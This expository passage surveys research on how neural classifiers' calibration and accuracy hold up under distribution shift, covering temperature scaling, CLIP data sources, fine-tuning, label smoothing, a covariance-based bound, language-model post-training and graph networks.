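*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that, in most cases, networks trained on more environments (here, image sources) had a smaller difference between training error and error on a new source. But the results fluctuated when the new source was photographs, and the number of training sources mattered less when it was clip art. The experiment measured error rates, not calibration.

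The number of environments needed can be much larger than Wald and colleagues' theorem suggests. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) studies linear predictors that output sets of labels and must include the right label often enough for every class. For success on the training environments to carry over to new ones, its theorem requires a number of environments proportional to

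K² · (d + ln(K/δ)) / ε²

where d is the number of dimensions and ε the tolerance. For two classes, ten dimensions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,500 times a constant. The theorem also assumes that, for each class, the covariances in different environments differ only by a scaling factor.

How the training environments differ matters as much as how many there are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the right factors do not vary across environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves this for environments that differ only in how the label shifts the means of the spurious features. If those means are the same in every training environment, no amount of data can separate the spurious features from the invariant ones. An engineer who wants a classifier to ignore technicians' marks therefore needs data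 from hospitals that use the marks differently, and has to know or guess that the marks matter before choosing the hospitals.

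## What experiments show about the data behind real models

Engineers can rarely check the conditions of these theorems for a large network, but they can measure how its confidence changes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling on undistorted validation images calibrated the networks well on undistorted test images but often failed on distorted ones. For CIFAR-10, the scaled network's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 2.2% on the best quarter of the distorted sets and at least 18.0% on the worst quarter. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered the worst-quarter figure to 11.0%. On 37 million records of online advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median ECE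 under shift from 9.7% to 11.3%.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Guo and colleagues had found that modern networks were worse calibrated than older ones, but this was no longer true of the best recent models. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer families, which don't use convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), were among the best calibrated, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly as distortions grew stronger. Both families had been trained on very large datasets, but so had others with worse calibration. Minderer and colleagues therefore suggest that architecture is a major cause of the differences.

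### The amount of pretraining data

Many classifiers are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned for their task. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and fine-tuned on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for a smaller network, and 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36% for a larger one. More pretraining data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration.

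These networks also differed in how long they had trained, so Minderer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They pretrained on subsets of different sizes for the same number of steps and again found little consistent effect on calibration. This is good evidence about the amount of data because nothing else changed. Longer pretraining on the same data slightly increased the calibration error while reducing the number of wrong answers. However, they measured calibration only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the experiment does not show whether more pretraining data helps after a shift.

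Comparisons of ECE also depend on the number of bins. Suppose two perfectly calibrated networks each have 100 answers in a bin, with true accuracies of 50% and 95%. By chance, measured accuracy will typically differ from true accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the first network and under 2 points for the second. The less accurate network therefore looks worse calibrated, and the gap grows when bins hold fewer answers. In one comparison of BiT networks, changing the number of bins reversed the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration.

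### The source of the data

CLIP models learn from images and their captions, and can classify photographs without training on the task's labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. They compare a photograph with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and pick the closest match. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but later work shows that this depends on the CLIP model tested.

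Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The test images included sketches, artworks and photographs chosen for their difficulty. The CLIP models were trained on WIT, the collection behind the original CLIP, or on subsets of LAION containing 80 million to 2 billion images. Models from the two sources formed separate clusters when plotted by accuracy and calibration. Those trained on the smallest LAION subset were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. Minderer and colleagues mainly studied models trained on WIT, which may explain their more favourable result. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports the same pattern.

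This evidence is only correlational, because Tu and colleagues compared finished models that differ in architecture and training procedure as well as in data. Their findings also appear to conflict with the controlled experiment on BiT, where the amount of data hardly mattered. The two studies used different kinds of models, training methods and test images, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

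Temperature scaling removed much of the difference in calibration among CLIP models. After Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, on both ordinary and shifted images. Much of the difference between data sources may therefore have been general overconfidence or underconfidence, which a single temperature can correct. Temperature scaling held up better under shift for CLIP than for the networks that Ovadia and colleagues had tested.

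The source of the training data also affected how well CLIP models detected images from unknown classes. At the same accuracy, models trained on WIT did better than models trained on LAION in three of five tests. Fine-tuning on data with about 12,000 classes before fine-tuning on ImageNet improved detection in all five tests but did not change the calibration pattern. Like outlier exposure, this extra fine-tuning can help with unfamiliar inputs without making confidence match accuracy on familiar classes.

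*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) comes closer to an experiment on data sources, because it trains separate CLIP models on each of six collections. Models trained on Shutterstock, a collection of stock photographs, did best on sketches. Those trained on RedCaps, a collection from Reddit, were the most robust on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions. No source was best on every test. These results, like the WILDS results for varied environments, measure accuracy and not calibration.

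### Fine-tuning on a narrower dataset

A well-calibrated pretrained model can lose its calibration during fine-tuning. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) reports results for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five shifted versions of the dataset. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 68.3% to 81.5%, but average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly, from 58.4% to 57.5%. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on the shifted images rose from 7.4% to 21.9%, and from 9.6% to 28.0% for a smaller CLIP model.

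Each comparison starts from the same pretrained network, so differences in architecture or pretraining data cannot explain the change, but fine-tuning changes the training objective as well as the data. Tu and colleagues found instead that fine-tuned CLIP models tended to have both higher accuracy and lower calibration error. They call this a trade-off, although both changes are improvements. Differences in fine-tuning method could explain the conflict. In Oh and colleagues' tests, different methods applied to the same ImageNet data gave average errors between 7.9% and 21.9% on the shifted images.

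### Softened, noisy and unbalanced labels

Engineers can also change the labels through label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the right class to the others. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the right class gets a target probability of 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. A network that matches these targets has a confidence of 0.91. If all its answers are right, it is underconfident by 0.09. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 91% and its confidence stays the same, it becomes calibrated. At 70% accuracy and the same confidence, it is overconfident by 0.21.

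Minderer and colleagues tested this by training one architecture on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. On distorted photographs, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, though the best amount depended on how strong the distortion was. After temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of distortion, so smoothing had mostly lowered confidence in general. Oh and colleagues found that smoothing without temperature scaling reduced the average ECE on shifted images from 18.0% to 12.6%.

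Mixup, a form of data augmentation, blends pairs of training examples. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, its label gives those two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Minderer and colleagues mention augmentation as a proposed remedy for miscalibration but do not test it separately. Because mixup, like label smoothing, makes labels less certain, it could lower ECE under shift for the same reason. Testing this would require comparing networks after temperature scaling and at several strengths of shift.

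Label noise can raise or lower a classifier's confidence. If a random tenth of the labels in a two-class training set are wrong, a classifier that perfectly learns the noisy label frequencies assigns a probability of 0.9 to an answer that is always right, so it is underconfident. A network large enough to memorise the wrong labels may instead be very confident. In Minderer and colleagues' comparison, networks pretrained on social media hashtags, which are noisy labels, were worse calibrated for their accuracy than similar networks pretrained on cleaner labels. The networks also differed in architecture and training data, so the result does not isolate the effect of noise.

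The effect of class imbalance is easier to calculate. Suppose one patient in ten is ill, and an engineer balances the training set so that half the patients are ill. This multiplies the odds of illness by nine. A patient with a true probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 1, so an otherwise perfect classifier outputs 0.5. Dividing the classifier's odds by nine corrects the error if the change is a pure label shift.

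Real data can combine a shift in class shares with other problems. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that networks trained on a set of retinal scans often gave the same wrong answer even after small changes to the image. Class shares differed between the official training and test sets. Correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and the stability of their answers, though this gap does not measure calibration. When the researchers created a similar difference in a set of ordinary photographs, the same problem appeared, which supports a causal effect of class shares.

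### Correlated features and the covariance bound

Oh and colleagues also propose a measurable property of the data that should limit calibration error after a shift. It depends on how strongly the features vary together, where the features may be the values in a network's last hidden layer. Rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance matrix then contains the correlations between features. For two features with correlation ρ, it is

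[1, ρ; ρ, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the singular values of this matrix are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The smallest, σ_min, measures how much the data vary in the direction in which they vary least.

Suppose two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.9 among the training patients, so σ_min is 0.1. One predictor outputs 0.5 plus 0.1 times the first measurement, and another outputs 0.5 plus 0.1 times the second. Their mean squared difference on the training patients is only 0.002, because the measurements usually rise and fall together. The difference grows to 0.02 if the correlation drops to zero among later patients, and to 0.038 if the correlation becomes −0.9. If the measurements diverge in few training patients, the training data therefore contain little information about which predictor to trust after the shift.

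For d features, the theorem has the form

error after the shift ≤ error before the shift + d/σ_min + Δ + sampling error

Here "error" is the mean squared difference between the classifier's probability and that of a calibrated reference predictor, and Δ is the joint error of the best single predictor for both distributions. The theorem assumes that

- there are two classes, and the shift is a covariate shift
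- the classifier's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature
- each feature keeps its own distribution, so that only the relations between features change
- every pair of features follows a joint Gaussian distribution.

The proof also assumes that the error is larger after the shift than before it.

The bound holds but is too loose to certify anything in practice. Each rescaled feature has a variance of 1, so the singular values average 1 and the smallest cannot exceed 1. This makes the term d/σ_min at least d, the number of features. The bound is thus at least 2 with two features and at least 512 with 512 features, but the mean squared difference between two probabilities never exceeds 1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems quite loose for models with many features.

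The looseness comes from a step in the proof that replaces the difference between two errors with their ratio. An earlier result by Dong and Ma, which the proof uses, bounds the ratio and is more informative. Under these assumptions, the mean squared difference between two predictors can grow by at most a factor of d/σ_min. In the blood example this factor is 20, so 0.002 can become at most 0.04. The proof also applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, which do not satisfy it. For example, the squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, but the squared differences from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A corrected version would need larger constants.

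### Tests of the covariance idea

A quantity in a bound can be useful even when the bound itself is not. Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data with 1,000 features. Networks with a larger σ_min and better calibration before the shift tended to have lower errors after it. After the shift, the best networks had an ECE of 24.8% with ordinary training and 17.8% with a constraint that raises σ_min. Self-distillation, in which a network learns partly from the softer predictions of an earlier network, gave 17.2%, and using both methods gave 16.0%.

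This experiment varied the training method but used the same training data for every network, so it provides no direct evidence that collecting data with less correlated features would help. The shift also changed the means and sizes of individual input features, which the theorem assumes stay the same. The reported values of σ_min, from 2.1 to 6.6, exceed 1, the maximum under the theorem's definition, so they must be on a different scale.

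The table shows the corresponding results for CLIP. All the fine-tuned models used a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with the text for its class. The figures for shifted images are averages over the five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 58.4% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
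| Contrastive | 82.7% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 18.4% |
| With constraint | 82.5% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| With self-distillation | 83.0% | 62.3% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| With both | 83.1% | 62.6% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

Almost all the improvement in calibration under shift came from self-distillation. The constraint alone reduced the ECE on shifted images by 0.3 percentage points (before rounding), and adding it to self-distillation increased the ECE slightly. The original CLIP model was still the best calibrated on shifted images, although it was less accurate. These results support self-distillation as a training method but provide little evidence that σ_min is the reason it works.

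### Text and language models

During pretraining, language models learn to predict the next word or word fragment, using the usual training loss for classifiers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can use objectives without this property.

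Post-training that rewards only right answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. The model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, its average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always gives A, its average reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is right for only 60% of the questions.

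Many post-training methods weaken this effect by penalising the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. If the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best probability for A is about 0.92. The model is still overconfident by 0.32, even though the questions have not changed. A language model's miscalibration may therefore come from the post-training objective rather than from the text it learned from or a distribution shift.

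Classifiers can also fail to become less confident on unfamiliar topics. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small text classifier on messages from ten internet discussion groups, then tested it on messages from ten other groups and on sentences from an unrelated collection. The classifier was right on 95.5% of new messages from the familiar groups. Most methods gave more uncertain predictions for the unrelated sentences, but only averages of several networks were consistently more uncertain about the unfamiliar groups. Temperature scaling hardly helped. As with photographs, unfamiliar inputs were harder to detect when they resembled the training data.

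This network was tiny compared with current language models, so its results are weak evidence about them. Oh and colleagues suggest testing their covariance theorem on language models but have not done so. Multicalibration can correct a language model's confidence for different groups of questions, but it needs labelled answers from those groups. Neither the calculation nor the discussion-group experiment identifies a property of the training text that would predict calibration on a new topic, language or task.

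### Networks on graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. To classify a node, a simple graph network averages the features of its neighbours. Homophily, h, is the share of links that join nodes of the same class. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* analyses theoretically how a change in homophily affects confidence when each node has many neighbours.

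Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a feature has means of r and −r in them and noise with variance s². For a node of the first class with d neighbours, the neighbours' average has

mean (2h − 1)r and variance (4h(1 − h)r² + s²)/d

The mean is positive when most neighbours belong to the node's own class. The log odds of that class are proportional to the mean divided by the variance, the same ratio as in the earlier hospital example. If this ratio changes by a factor of κ, a classifier calibrated on the old graph needs its logit difference multiplied by κ.

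With r = s = 1 and the same number of neighbours in both graphs, a fall in homophily from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a κ of about 0.28, and only 65% of answers given with 0.9 confidence are right. Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 3.6 restores calibration. If homophily rises instead, the network becomes underconfident. If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.4, κ becomes negative and only 35% of answers given with 0.9 confidence are right, so no positive temperature can restore calibration.

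In this model, a single temperature is enough to restore calibration if the shift affects all nodes equally, but its value depends on both graphs. Calculating the new graph's homophily directly requires its node labels, so the paper's method instead estimates accuracy on the new graph without labels. The method halved the calibration error in simulations but was unreliable on five real graphs. A single temperature chosen with the new labels restored calibration on all five, so the difficulty was in estimating the size of the correction without labels.

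### Whether tests on ordinary data predict calibration after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues, however, found that the best-calibrated architectures on ordinary photographs were also the best calibrated on several shifted datasets. They attribute the difference to having compared architectures, whereas Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for improving calibration. A low ECE on ordinary data may therefore help an engineer choose an architecture but be a poor guide to adjusting a network of that architecture.

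Oh and colleagues' experiments show the second problem. When they raised the weight of self-distillation from 1 to 2, the ECE on ordinary photographs rose from 3.9% to 6.3%, but the average ECE on shifted images fell from 10.0% to 7.8%. An engineer who looked only at ordinary photographs would have chosen the network with worse calibration on shifted images.

Accuracy after a shift is often easier to predict. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set, many networks lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. Their accuracy on the new set was close to a linear function of their accuracy on the old one. Mania and Sra (2020) prove in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* that this happens when more accurate networks are right on nearly everything that less accurate ones get right, and the shift does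 not greatly change how often particular combinations of networks are right or wrong.

For pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet networks, the less accurate network was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of images. This alone does not guarantee that accuracies before and after a shift fall on a line. In an example from Mania and Sra, three networks have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% before a shift and 50%, 90% and 90% after it. Both conditions together limit deviations from a line, but only loosely. For perfectly ordered networks with accuracies from 21% to 83% and a shift as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the bound allows deviations of about 11 percentage points.

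Such a line could help estimate overconfidence. Suppose it predicts an accuracy of 64% for a new network whose average confidence on the shifted images is 75%. The network is then probably overconfident by about 11 percentage points on average. Measuring confidence requires no labels, but finding the line requires testing other networks on labelled examples from the new distribution. The estimate is also only an average, so it could miss large errors at particular confidence levels.

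Another idea is to change each input slightly and see whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes, including small rotations, blur and noise. They prove that such a change can alter the answer only if the top logit's lead over the next is at most √2 times the length of the vector of changes in the logits. For example, if the lead is 3 and this length is 2, the lead can shrink by at most 2.83, so the answer stays the same. Stability therefore largely repeats information already in the original logits.

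The experiments support this explanation. On unaltered images, a score based on stability was worse than ordinary confidence at identifying wrong answers in every family of models. For one group of image networks, its AUC was 0.057 lower, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among images with similar leads, the size of the change in the logits predicted errors with an AUC of only 0.515, hardly better than guessing.

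Stability did add information when noise distorted the photographs, but this advantage did not extend to kinds of shift absent from training. Stability also helped detect images in which an attacker had changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC for confidence was 0.37, which means that altered images tended to receive higher confidence than unaltered ones.
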